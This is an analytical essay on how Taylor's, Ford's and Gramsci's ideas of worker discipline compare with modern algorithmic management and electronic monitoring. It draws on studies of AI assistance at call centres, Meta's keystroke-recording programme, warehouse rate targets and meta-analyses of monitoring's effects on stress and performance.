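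Managers chose which agents got the tool and when, so this was not a true experiment. The company also ran a small pilot with about 50 randomly selected agents, and its results were similar. But the data lacked records of the pilot's control group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to compare the chosen agents with everyone else. The study also covers only one company and a model that is now many generations old. The estimate is still good evidence that software can pass on some of what skilled workers know.

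Taylor meant the knowledge to stay with the planners, but the support agents got some of it back by learning from the software. When the software failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, and the gain was greatest among those who had followed its advice closely. The wording of the weaker agents' chats also came to resemble that of the stronger ones. These results are evidence against the idea that capturing workers' knowledge always leaves them less skilled.

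It may nonetheless leave experienced workers in a weaker position. If a newcomer needs two months to reach a standard that used to take more than six, the employer has less reason to keep someone for her experience. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses for hitting targets made up 20 to 40 per cent of an agent's pay. If those targets were set relative to other agents' performance, the best agents' chats would be training colleagues to overtake them. The data do not include individual pay, so they cannot show whether any agent earned less as a result.

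The employer may lose something too. The best agents followed the suggestions more over time, although this made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the tool will have fewer original solutions to learn from.

In 2026 the technology company Meta tried something closer to Taylor's original plan with its own office staff. It announced in April that a programme called the Model Capability Initiative would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers) need "real examples of how people actually use them". Meta said it would not use the data for anything else, which would make the programme different from the monitoring of warehouse workers. *Teaching AI to Do Your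 Job* (Token Runner, 2026) cites a memo, first reported by The Verge, in which Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, hoped for a workplace where agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them.

At first staff could not opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), they feared it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared they were training their replacements. In early June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Then an engineer found that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta had suspended the programme. It was still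 suspended two months later, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it came back. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

The machinists at Midvale could keep their knowledge from Taylor by working slowly and saying little. Meta's staff revealed how they typed every time they used a keyboard, so they had to object openly. They got much of what they wanted, though the leak may have helped them as much as the petition did.

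### The argument over digital Taylorism

Many writers call this digital Taylorism. Their argument echoes Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which held that employers tighten their control by taking the skill out of work. They do this mainly by separating conception from execution, so that managers decide how to do a job and workers carry it out. Akgöz (2024), in *Old Wine in New Bottles, or Novel Challenges?*, finds this thesis in Altenried's earlier book, *The Digital Factory* (2022), which covers warehouses, video games, crowdwork and social media. Altenried argues there that the factory has changed form and spread rather than ended. Pizzolato reports that Altenried treats the digital factory as an unexpected offspring of Taylor's system. Altenried does not claim that the system has simply returned.

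Stark and Pais reject the comparison for platforms, which they argue have rules without bureaucracy and rankings without ranks, and do much of their monitoring for purposes other than discipline. Stark and Vanden Broeck later argued more generally, in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, that algorithmic management should not be treated as a way of supervising labour at all, because the same methods also organise customers, suppliers and professionals whom the company does not employ. They write that Taylor's system treated people as programmable machines, whereas algorithmic management treats machines as capable of learning.

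The two sides largely agree about the picker. Software chooses her next item and times her, and she answers to a manager, who answers to another manager. This is very close to Braverman's separation of conception from execution. Stark and Vanden Broeck class Amazon's distribution centres as scientific management and reserve the term "algorithmic management" for its platforms. Stark and Pais call the warehouses an extreme example of direct disciplinary control. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "algorithmic management" means. If it means any software that does a manager's job, much of it is Taylorism by the critics' own account.

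Stark and Pais treat the Deliveroo courier as an exception to their theory, even though he has no foreman, can decline an order and is judged by customers. In a note, they name Deliveroo, the grocery-delivery company Instacart and Amazon's warehouses as places where central power can go together with "algorithmic despotism". They were right to make the exception, because the app chooses the order and guides the courier through the city, which leaves him little to plan. Braverman's distinction describes his working day fairly well, but Stark and Pais explain better why he cannot find out who penalised him. Their theory fits an eBay seller more closely, since she decides what to sell and nobody plans her work.

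The call-centre agent fits neither account neatly. She works out what is wrong with the customer's software herself and may ignore every suggestion the machine makes. The machine has learned, as Stark and Vanden Broeck would expect, but she is still accountable in the ordinary way to a manager, who goes over her work with her once a week. Customers rate her in a survey, and the company uses the result as one measure of her productivity. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, is also evidence that agents do more than carry out instructions. Agents with an AI assistant replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, even in later stages of the chat where the assistant no longer operated. Braverman's argument is more useful for understanding what the employer has gained, which is a copy of the best agents' methods that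 it keeps when they leave.

Akgöz objects instead that talk of digital Taylorism may exaggerate what the software does, because researchers know too little about how people use it. Amazon's managers, for example, can excuse a gap or edit a record. Akgöz also notes that Taylor's own system varied with the politics of the country that adopted it. In the Berlin office of a Chinese-owned games company, Altenried found a works council, an elected body that represents employees. Such councils are rare in the games industry but standard in many older German industries because of what German workers won after 1918.

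Braverman's division between those who plan work and those who carry it out can also exist among managers. According to Akgöz, the sociologist Harold Wilensky predicted in 1960 that automation would give top managers the kind of control over middle managers that Taylor had given supervisors over workers. The Amazon managers who hid hours in the system to improve their figures were under similar control.

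## The new type of worker, at work and at home

Gramsci argues in several steps that a new method of production needs a new type of worker. He scattered these steps over the notes and never set them out in order, but they fit together into an argument that starts in the factory and extends to the worker's home.

### How outside pressure becomes second nature

Industrial work demands habits of order, exactness and precision that nobody is born with. Gramsci describes the history of industry as a long and often bloody struggle against "animality", his word for the instincts that get in the way. Before there were factories, wandering peoples who took up farming also had to subdue their instincts, with a loss of life that he thought nobody could describe. He saw even the instincts that employers were fighting in his own day as an advance on more primitive ones. Maltese concludes that, in Gramsci's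 view, resistance to a new routine comes from older training so deeply absorbed that it feels natural.

Before his arrest Gramsci had read William James's *The Principles of Psychology*, and Maltese thinks James's theory of habit influenced him. Gramsci thought that intellectual work, like manual work, required drill. In a letter to his elder son he wrote that sitting at a desk, ordering one's thoughts and writing them down takes an apprenticeship, sometimes a harder one than a manual worker's.

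Taylorism breaks up the old psycho-physical nexus of skilled work, the tie between a worker's mind and his hands. Something similar seems to have happened in the kitchens of Whole Foods, an American grocery chain that Amazon bought in 2017. *Whole Worker Surveillance* (Glaberson, Tucker and Solki, 2026), an illustrated booklet openly hostile to Amazon, contains accounts collected from Whole Foods workers over two years. One worker in prepared foods remembered inventing recipes to use up ingredients that were nearly out of date, before managers higher up standardised everything. Another had liked working in the kitchen until the job became finishing a list, and then moved to customer service.

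Gramsci thought that industry was still at the stage where employers impose the new habits from outside and workers follow them mechanically. The habits had great practical value but had not yet become "second nature", so presumably workers would drop them if the pressure stopped. Maltese shows that Gramsci added this point when he revised the note in 1934. In the same revision he added "education" (his quotation marks) as an alternative to the "selection" of people suited to the new civilisation. Gramsci runs the two together, although an employer who educates changes the people he has, while one who selects keeps those who already fit and gets rid of the others.

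Gramsci wrote that in this selection part of the old working class would be "pitilessly eliminated from the world of labour", and perhaps from the world altogether. Earlier societies had treated the weak and the non-conforming in the same way. He expected a new psycho-physical nexus to follow, "undoubtedly superior" to the old one.

### Drink, sex and the next day's work

A worker's life at home matters to this argument because the new method exhausts him. If he spends his evenings drinking, he will be worse at his job the next day and will eventually collapse. Gramsci did not believe that Ford cared about the worker's humanity or spirituality, which Gramsci said the new industry smashed immediately. The moral rules were meant to keep the worker's mind and body in balance outside the factory. High wages made these rules more pressing, since a man with more money could do himself more harm.

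Gramsci called alcohol the most dangerous destroyer of labouring power. He therefore thought Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was undoubtedly connected with the rationalisation of work. The state had to take over if employers could not keep their workers sober.

Gramsci also argued that a man who came to work after a night of sexual "excess" was no good for timed, automatic movements, and that chasing women took more leisure than a wage-earner had. "It seems clear that the new industrialism wants monogamy," he wrote. He compared the new worker to a peasant who comes home tired and wants his own wife, without any games of seduction.

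Many Europeans laughed at Ford's inspectors and saw only puritan hypocrisy. Gramsci replied that people who laughed would never understand what was happening in America. A rule against drink helps production whether or not the man who enforces it believes in it. He did find hypocrisy among the rich, who could afford bootleg liquor when most workers could not, and who divorced more often. He expected their example to make the discipline harder to impose on everyone else.

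The employer also had a financial reason to look after his workers. Gramsci compared the whole workforce of a firm, the "collective worker", to a machine that cannot be repeatedly taken apart and fitted with new parts without considerable loss. He made a similar point about cities with few births, which had to keep spending heavily to train newcomers from the countryside. Both remarks depend on workers being expensive to replace.

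### Ford's Sociological Department

In January 1914 Ford announced that his workers would earn at least five dollars a day, about twice the going rate. About $2.70 of this was the basic wage. The rest was a "profit share", which a worker received if the company approved of how he lived. To decide who qualified, Ford greatly enlarged his Sociological Department under the personnel manager John R. Lee. *Fordist Applied Research in the Era of the Five-Dollar Day* (Loizides and Sonnad, 2004) reconstructs the department's work from the company's archive. It quotes a statement in the papers of Samuel Marquis, the Episcopalian minister who later ran the department, that there was "no connection whatever" between a man's labour and his share.

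Men of 22 and over had to show thrift and sobriety, and married men also had to take good care of their families. Younger men, and women of any age, at first qualified only if they were the sole support of someone else. The investigators all came from inside the company, and Lee boasted that none of them had training in sociology. They drove around Detroit with interpreters and asked neighbours whether a man drank, what he did in the evenings and whether he saved. Workers had to produce bank statements, rent receipts and marriage certificates. *Checking on Ford Employees Home Conditions*, a catalogue entry from The Henry Ford, the museum that Ford founded, adds that the department monitored children's school attendance and divorce filings.

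If a man failed, the company held back his share and returned less of it the longer he took to reform. Marquis gave the percentages in a speech to bankers. The sums below assume a man on the basic wage, whose share came to about $60 a month.

| Time he took to satisfy the company | Share held back | Proportion returned | Sum returned | Sum lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $60 | 100% | $60 | $0 |
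| Two months | $120 | 75% | $90 | $30 |
| Three months | $180 | 60% | $108 | $72 |
| Five months | $300 | 25% | $75 | $225 |

A man who took five months to change lost more than eighty days' basic pay, which went into a charity fund for other employees. If he had not changed after six months, the company told him to find work elsewhere. The schedule gave workers a strong reason to change quickly, or at least to appear to.

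The first round of visits, which ended in April 1914, caused a good deal of anger. Lee admitted that his men had been "muck-raking", and that many workers had probably lost their share because of bad interpreting. He still wanted agitators weeded out, but he told the investigators to look for a man's good points next time, and not to enter anyone's house in a way they would dislike in their own. He also warned them that a home visited on a Monday morning, after Sunday's revelry, might look different on Tuesday.

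The department sorted workers into four classes, from men firmly settled in thrifty ways to those who could not or would not qualify. Almost all the white American workers were in the first class. Investigators rarely bothered them and made further visits mainly to recent immigrants from southern and eastern Europe. *Document Noting Living Conditions of Ford Motor Company Employees, According to Nationality*, a sheet from January 1917 held by The Henry Ford, rates workers' homes as good, fair or poor by nationality. The department also ran an English school, whose 72 lessons covered bathing and clean teeth as well as safety and citizenship. According to Loizides and Sonnad, the first group Ford dismissed after setting up the department was 700 Eastern Orthodox workers who had stayed at home to celebrate Christmas by their own calendar.

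Much of what the investigators wanted was therefore an American way of life. Some of this helped production directly, since a man who understands English can follow instructions and warnings, but it is harder to see how a clean yard helped work on the magneto line. Gramsci hardly mentions the immigrants and explains the whole programme by the needs of production, so he underestimates the role of American nationalism.

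From 1917, investigators visited a worker once after he was hired, and again only if he or a company official asked. Henry Ford gradually lost interest, and Marquis resigned in January 1921, according to SNAC's *Ford Motor Company. Sociological Dept*, an entry in a directory of archives. By 1922 Ford was calling it out of date to pry into employees' private concerns. But "spotters" took over some of the investigators' work and watched the men in secret.

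### Did the inspections change anyone?

About 60 per cent of Ford's workers qualified for the profit share after the first round of visits. The figure reached 69 per cent by the middle of 1914, 87 per cent by the end of the year and about 90 per cent in 1916. These men appeared to have acquired new habits in a couple of years.

Some workers probably had changed how they lived. But the figure would also have risen if the company dismissed men who failed, if young men turned 22, or if workers learned what to tell an investigator. The standard changed too, since Lee had told his staff to stop hunting for faults and the company later admitted more women and single men. The percentages don't separate these causes or show how anyone lived once the visits became rare.

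Historians disagree about whether the department succeeded. Loizides and Sonnad think it did, and that it became redundant once it had largely achieved its aim of a stable and efficient workforce. They contrast this with the older view of Allan Nevins, who saw a humanitarian effort that failed and gave way to a harsher regime. Gramsci calls the inspections necessities of the new methods of work, but in the same passage he also calls them failures, in parentheses and without giving a reason.

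The two judgements are hard to reconcile. Ford went on making cars on moving lines after giving up most of the home visits, and mass production also survived the repeal of Prohibition. A defender of Gramsci could answer that the habits had formed by then, or that other pressures, such as the spotters and the fear of unemployment, had replaced the visits. The most sensible reading is probably that a method of work needs some way of life that fits it, and that Ford's inspectors were a clumsy first attempt to create one. This claim is weaker and harder to test, because almost any way of life counts as fitting as long as people keep turning up for work.

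### Women, monogamy and the "superior" worker

Gramsci's new worker is a man with a wife at home. Somebody has to cook, wash and look after the children if an exhausted man is to be fit by morning. Gramsci never counts this as work, which is odd for a writer so interested in how workers recover their strength. Ford did count it, at least on paper. He wrote that the wife does the work in the home and that the shop must pay them both, although under his plan the money normally went to the husband. Loizides and Sonnad mention one case in which investigators gave it to the wife because the man had neglected his family.

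Elsewhere in the notes Gramsci takes women more seriously, and says that the most important ethical and civil question connected with sex is the formation of a new feminine personality. He thinks women need genuine independence from men and a new way of thinking about themselves, and advises caution about new laws until they have both. He does not reconcile this with the "sure and unfailing" wife his worker comes home to, a role that a genuinely independent woman might well refuse.

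Gramsci's case for monogamy depends on the idea that sex uses up nervous energy needed for work, but he gives no evidence for this. He wanted statistics on how far each social group in America departed from the official morality, and he stated what they would show without having them. Marriage may suit an employer for the simpler reason that a man with children to feed can't easily quit.

The confidence in a "superior" outcome has even less support, because Gramsci never says what would make the new nexus better, or for whom. Maltese uses Gramsci's writing on psychoanalysis to defend him against the reading, associated with Mario Manacorda's 1970 book, that he welcomed machine discipline more or less wholesale. In the opening note of notebook 22, Gramsci treats the spread of psychoanalysis after the war as an expression of the growing moral coercion that state and society exerted on individuals.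 There was mental illness in his own family, and in a 1930 letter about his wife, Julka Schucht, he connected her distress with the frantic pace of modern life, then mentioned American methods of work and the industrialists' inspectors. By 1933 he thought the soundest part of Freud's work was the demand to study the illnesses that come with making any "collective man".

Maltese is right that this passage is not the work of a simple enthusiast for the assembly line. But it shows only that Gramsci knew creating the new type of worker would cause harm, and his description of that worker as "undoubtedly superior" remains a hope.

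### Discipline for whom?

One Whole Foods worker told Glaberson and colleagues that the cameras in the shop made it feel like working "in the Panopticon". The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where inmates could never tell whether the guard in the central tower was watching them. Michel Foucault made it famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), in which he argued that people who may be watched at any moment start to supervise themselves.

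Foucault and Gramsci both describe how institutions train bodies to be useful and obedient. Foucault traces the techniques, such as the timetable, the drill and the examination, through armies, schools and hospitals as well as workshops. He links their spread to the growth of capitalism, but he does not treat power as the property of one class. Gramsci starts from a particular method of production and asks which habits it requires, which class imposes them and which class has to acquire them. He expects the habits to change if the method does. He also thinks it matters who is in charge, and allows that workers might one day set their own discipline.

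Foucault's account fits the cameras at Whole Foods well, because the workers say managers may be watching at any time. It fits a barcode scanner less well, because an Amazon picker who knows the system has no doubt that it records every scan.

Gramsci's approach better explains what an employer does not measure. Whole Foods workers said they could get into trouble for missing a productivity target after many customers had interrupted them, and that the company had no system for counting the customers they helped. This omission makes more sense if managers record the output they want more of and treat the rest as interruption than if they simply want to make workers visible.

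### Training people or replacing them

Suppose the average rate of the ten pickers in the earlier example rises from 295 to 303 units an hour. Each picker may have become faster by 8 units an hour. Or the employer may have replaced the two slowest, who picked 250 and 260, with newcomers who pick at the old average of 295. Both changes produce the same average, but in the second case nobody has acquired a habit.

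Telling the two apart would require following the same workers over time and seeing what they do when their work is no longer counted. The best such evidence comes from the call-centre agents in the previous section, who kept some of their gain in speed when the software failed. But their software suggested what to say to a customer, whereas a picker who sees her rate on a screen learns only that she is slow.

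The evidence for monitoring by itself is much weaker. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports on a research review by Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, who found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. König thinks it will matter less than employers assume. If workers often perform no better even while they are monitored, monitoring is unlikely to have given them lasting habits.

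Selection can also begin before anyone is hired. Ford's employment office asked a man for little more than his name, age, address and family, and checked his sight and hearing. The company hired him first and tried to reform him afterwards. Workers told Glaberson and colleagues that Whole Foods now hires through an AI system called Sage, which rates applicants' traits and steers them towards different roles. One applicant was puzzled by a question about whether he was empathetic, which came with images of a tree and a hot dog. Whether or not such a test measures anything useful, an employer who trusts it has less reason to spend money on changing people later.

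The employer also has less reason to keep his workers. Gramsci pointed out that building a skilled team in a factory had never been easy, and that firms often kept such teams on during a slack period rather than lose them. In an Amazon warehouse, software coordinates the work, and newcomers learn to follow it so quickly that the company can hire them just for Christmas. Because so much of the "collective worker" is now software, the company can break it up quite easily.

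Of Gramsci's premises, the stable workforce is therefore the one that least fits work today. An employer who can replace a picker in a few days does not need her to sleep well for the next ten years. Other workers managed by algorithm, such as experienced support agents and pharmacists, take much longer to replace, so their employers still have the motive Gramsci described for looking after them.

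### When the target moves

Workers can form habits only around something constant. Once Ford's engineers had settled the speed of the magneto line, the men could get used to it as long as it stayed the same. At Whole Foods, managers introduced a scanning device as an aid to food safety, and one worker had to make a certain number of scans with it each week. The company raised the number without announcing the change, and the worker ended up on a list for falling 75 scans short.

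A simple model shows the difference. Let d be the gap between a worker's usual pace and her target, and suppose that each week she closes a share a of it while the target rises by g. Then

d_next = (1 − a)·d + g

If the target stays the same, g is zero and the gap shrinks towards zero. A worker who starts 30 units an hour short and closes a fifth of the gap each week is only about 3 short after ten weeks. If the target rises by 2 units every week, she is still about 12 short after ten weeks, and the gap never falls below g/a, which is 10, even though she keeps working faster.

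Real targets can't rise for ever, because workers' bodies have limits, and an employer may well stop raising targets before reaching those limits. But a target set relative to colleagues' pace can keep rising for a while, as in the model, if those colleagues keep speeding up.

A warehouse picker whose target keeps changing can still learn to use the scanner and find her way around the aisles without thinking. She may also get into the habit of checking her rate and hurrying when it drops. But she can't internalize the target itself, so she has to keep looking it up or hearing about it from a manager. In Gramsci's terms, the discipline remains external by design, rather than because the workers are new to it.

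### Counting "please" and "thank you"

Service workers, unlike those on Ford's assembly line, have to be pleasant to customers, and their employers sell this manner along with the product. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in 1983. Managers can now use software to check workers' manner more often than any supervisor could.

In February 2026, 500 American Burger King restaurants were testing headsets with an AI voice called Patty, which runs on OpenAI's technology. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that workers can ask Patty how to make a menu item, and that it warns managers when a drink is running low. It can also detect when staff use words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and report this to managers. Burger King said Patty was a coaching tool and "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". eWeek's *Burger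 King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* adds that managers see aggregated figures on how often staff use such words, along with summaries for each location.

Aggregate figures protect a worker less in a small restaurant than in a large one. If only one person takes orders at the drive-through all afternoon, the manager can tell who didn't say thank you. The headset makes this possible, though Burger King may never use the figures in this way.

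This sort of courtesy could become second nature more easily than a moving rate, because the words stay the same and plenty of people already say "thank you" without thinking. The worker might acquire no more than a verbal tic, since a bored "thank you" contains the same key words as a warm one. Some employers try to detect the feeling as well. Knowable Magazine notes that they can now monitor the tone and pitch of conversations with customers, and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* mentions attempts to infer emotional states from workers' data. A worker under such a system would have to sound friendly as well as say the words. This goes further than Taylor did by extending the demand for exact habits to her voice, though it still applies only during her shift.

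### Steps, sleep and heartbeats

Workplace wellness schemes are the closest modern equivalent of Ford's home visits. Employers offer meditation apps, online therapy and wearable devices that track steps, heart rate or stress. For *A checkup on privacy risks posed by digital wellness benefits* (2023), Marketplace interviewed Tamara Nopper and Eve Zelickson of the research group Data & Society, who had studied these benefits. Zelickson said that the outside companies behind the apps commonly collect data with little transparency.

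In *Limitless Worker Surveillance*, Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz (2017) argue that wellness programmes and productivity apps may leave American workers open to monitoring by their employers around the clock, because the law does too little to prevent it. They start from the principle that no one should have to trade privacy for a job. Under Ford's five-dollar day, workers traded their privacy for about $2.30 a day.

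Collecting data about someone's private life is different from changing it. Ford's investigators told workers what standard their home lives had to meet and withheld money until they met it. A wristband that counts an employee's steps does neither by itself. If her employer discounts her health insurance for walking a certain distance each day, he is acting much more like Ford, even if the discount is small and she can refuse.

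| Practice | What the employer can learn | What it requires outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's home visits | Savings, drinking, housing, family life | Thrift, sobriety and a clean home, on pain of losing the share |
| A wellness app without rewards | Possibly steps, heart rate or stress | Nothing |
| A wellness app with rewards | The same | Exercise or rest, for those who want the reward |
| A sensor that detects sleepiness at work | Signs of a bad night | Enough sleep, in effect |
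| A warehouse rate | Units per hour | Nothing directly |

Data about workers can harm them even if it doesn't change their habits. The health-benefits company Castlight has analysed insurance claims and searches for fertility advice to predict which employees were likely to become pregnant. Such a prediction gives a woman no instructions about how to live, and she may not know it exists, but a manager could use it against her. Gramsci's argument is little help here, because he was interested in employers who tried to reform their workers and had no reason to consider employers who sort workers without their knowledge.

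Sensors at work may also give an employer the kind of information about workers' private lives that Ford sought through home visits. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, discusses tools that detect signs of sleepiness and heart trouble. Eight of the people and organisations that GAO consulted said that surveillance used for safety can reduce injuries. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel may kill someone, so there is a good case for a device that detects sleepiness. But the same device also detects it in a man who arrives after a night of "excess", without his employer having to question the neighbours.

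Productivity records have a similar effect. Ford inspected workers' homes in the belief that a man who lived properly would work properly, so the company used his private life as evidence of how well he would work. An employer with a log of every scan can measure the work directly. The software flags a warehouse picker only if she misses her target rate, whether or not she drinks every evening.

Ford's workers had to open their homes to the company, whereas some Whole Foods workers became wary of bringing their private lives to work. For the booklet on Whole Foods, Glaberson and colleagues asked 31 workers who believed the company monitored their in-person conversations how this affected them. Fifty-eight per cent said it made them less likely to talk about their personal lives with colleagues, or stopped them altogether, and 74 per cent said the same about socialising in general. The group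 is small, and everyone in it already believed the company was monitoring them, so the percentages are weak evidence about Whole Foods as a whole.

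## What the pace of work does to body and mind

Gramsci believed that a worker who had fully adapted to mechanical work could think more freely than before. Other writers complained that Taylorism cut manual labour off from the "human content" of work. In the note "Taylorism and the Mechanisation of the Worker", Gramsci answered them with the examples of scribes, compositors, shorthand writers and typists, whose trades people think of as intellectual.

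### The scribe who read too closely

According to Gramsci, a medieval scribe who took an interest in his text copied it badly. He changed the spelling and syntax, slipped into his own dialect, left out passages he could not understand and added his own comments. To copy well, he had to forget what the words meant and attend only to the shapes of the letters. A compositor had to break sentences into words and words into letters, then quickly pick the right pieces of lead. His mistakes showed how much the content interested him. Gramsci thought that ignoring a fascinating text was perhaps the greatest effort any trade could demand, but that the people who managed it did not die spiritually.

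Gramsci argues that once a gesture has settled in the muscles and nerves, it needs no attention, which leaves the worker's mind free, as it is on a walk. A worker with a free mind and an unsatisfying job may then have thoughts that are "far from conformist". Gramsci says only that this can happen, and only to a worker who has come through the "crisis of adaptation" without losing his job. He cites employers' "educative" schemes as evidence that they worried about it. Hoare and Nowell Smith presume he meant institutions like the trade school that Ford founded in 1916.

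The scribe illustrates the first step well but not the second. A man who fixes his attention on the letters has stopped thinking about the text, but his attention is still on the page, and it doesn't follow that he can think about his wages. Gramsci also says that medieval scribes wrote so slowly that they had too much time to reflect, and that the compositor's speed made it easier for him to become mechanical. If speed stops a man thinking about the text, it may stop him thinking about other things too. That leaves the comparison with walking to support the second step, but walking is unusual in that a walker sets his own pace and small mistakes rarely matter.

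### Is the mind still free?

A man on Ford's magneto line learned nothing new from one magneto to the next. Software gives the workers it manages a steady supply of instructions and scores, which may take up the attention that the line left free. The comparison below is reasoning from how four jobs work, without measurements of what workers think about during a shift. Such measurements could overturn it.

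| Job | What can become automatic | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picker | Reaching and scanning | A new location and item each time, and her rate |
| Driver with a camera on his face | Steering and braking | The road, and where he is looking |
| Call-centre agent whose speech software scores | Greetings and set phrases | What the caller means, and how she herself sounds |
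| Data labeller | Mouse movements and keyboard shortcuts | What the picture or text shows |

A warehouse picker's work is more like the compositor's than the assembly-line worker's. She gets a new instruction every few seconds and works best if she doesn't care whether the book in her hand is any good. If she walks between the shelves, she has some moments to herself. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots bring the shelves to her, often one straight after another, and at 300 picks an hour she has 12 seconds for each pick. This removes the walking, which was Gramsci's example of an activity that leaves the mind free.

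An experienced driver steers without thinking about it, and his mind wanders. A camera can detect where his eyes are pointing but not what he is thinking, so he can plan a strike while watching the road. He may also spend some of the day wondering how he looks to the camera. But a completely free mind is dangerous when driving, and a system that brings a driver's attention back to the road may benefit him.

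The call-centre agent is the opposite of Gramsci's example, because she fails if she ignores the meaning of what she hears. Software that scores her tone makes her attend to that as well, and the two can conflict. One researcher told GAO that such software could penalise an agent for not sounding cheerful on a call where that would be inappropriate. It can also wrongly penalise people with accents.

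A data labeller marks pictures or texts so that AI systems can learn from them. Drawing boxes around cars may become as automatic as setting type. But a labeller who has to decide whether a message is a threat or a joke must think about what it means, a habit that made scribes worse at copying.

The second step of Gramsci's argument is therefore weak for all four, at least while they are busy. The third step may hold without it. When a picker's rate drops because a conveyor has stopped, she can see the unfair number on her screen and has a reason to think about her employer, even if the work otherwise occupies her mind.

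### Does monitoring raise output?

Psychologists have measured output and stress far more often than workers' thoughts. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples and expressed each as a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they move together perfectly.

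| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These are small numbers. If an employer monitored half his workers and half of all his workers felt stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 or 56 per cent of the monitored workers felt stressed, against 44 or 45 per cent of the others. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects may do serious harm to people monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible if the effect lasts, but little of the data can show whether it does.

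Many of the studies were also very unlike real work. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratories, but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. The laboratory studies therefore probably understate the strain. The workplace correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.04, with an interval that included zero.

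Monitoring was much more strongly linked to stress and lower job satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it, and the correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it. But all the studies without feedback that produced these figures took place in a laboratory, and all but one of those with feedback took place in a workplace. The gap may therefore be due to the difference between real jobs and laboratory tasks rather than to feedback.

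Counterproductive behaviour includes working less than one could, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. The small rise in such behaviour is the closest these studies come to Gramsci's nonconformist worker. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may want to retaliate. Another possible explanation is that employers monitor more closely where people already misbehave. In either case, workers who waste materials haven't necessarily thought about why they do it.

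In *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), the wider review that found little gain in performance, König suggests that the effects may be small because opposite ones cancel out. If one picker hurries because of her scanner and another stops helping new colleagues, total output may stay the same even though both have changed how they work. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, a reprint of the Knowable Magazine article, gives König's other explanation: people briefly try harder and then return to their routines. It also describes a 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, covering more than 23,000 people, which found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but more stress with every type of monitoring. The two meta-analyses presumably share many studies, so they should not count as independent results.

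Monitoring may still work in some cases, even if its average effect is zero. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which monitored airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target to meet. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20 per cent after they were allowed, without explanation, to switch off the monitoring software. It did not fall among those who were told that they had earned the privilege by their good work. The software may therefore have helped, but telling workers why they could switch it off seems to have been just as effective.

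The averages are a poor guide to Amazon. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and only four of the samples on performance included a target. A picker may also lose her job over a low rate, unlike a student in a study who knows that somebody is counting pegs.

### A survey of American workers

The best evidence on strain across a whole workforce comes from Hertel-Fernandez's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,273 American workers for the study in July 2024. Sixty-eight per cent reported some form of electronic monitoring, 37 per cent said their employer monitored their productivity electronically, and 40 per cent said software assigned their schedules or tasks. Monitoring was more common among Black workers (82 per cent) and Hispanic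 workers (73 per cent) than among white workers (65 per cent), a difference Hertel-Fernandez attributes to their occupations and industries.

| What workers reported | Productivity never monitored | Productivity monitored all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working faster than is healthy or safe | 15% | 46% |
| Feeling anxious at work | 41% | 53% |
| An injury at work in the past year | About 4% | About 9% |
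| An injury that needed medical attention | 2% | 7% |
| An injury that needed time off | Under 1% | 5% |

These are correlations, and a hectic and dangerous workplace may be more likely both to monitor people and to injure them. Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for the characteristics of the workers and their workplaces, and the gap in injuries remained, at 9.6 per cent against 5.2 per cent. But no adjustment can account for every difference between jobs, and only about 90 people in the whole sample reported an injury. The gap in unsafe speed is much larger and more reliable, and it concerns the pace of work, which an employer hopes to change by counting units.

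The employer's purpose seemed to matter a lot. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring to discipline people, 57 per cent said that they worked too fast, compared with 14 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. Where workers thought the monitoring was there to protect them or improve their performance, Hertel-Fernandez found no link with unsafe speed or injury. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a worker who has to rush will readily conclude that the monitoring is there to punish her. Siegel and colleagues wanted to compare monitoring for the employer's benefit with monitoring for the worker's, but found too few studies to do so for stress or satisfaction.

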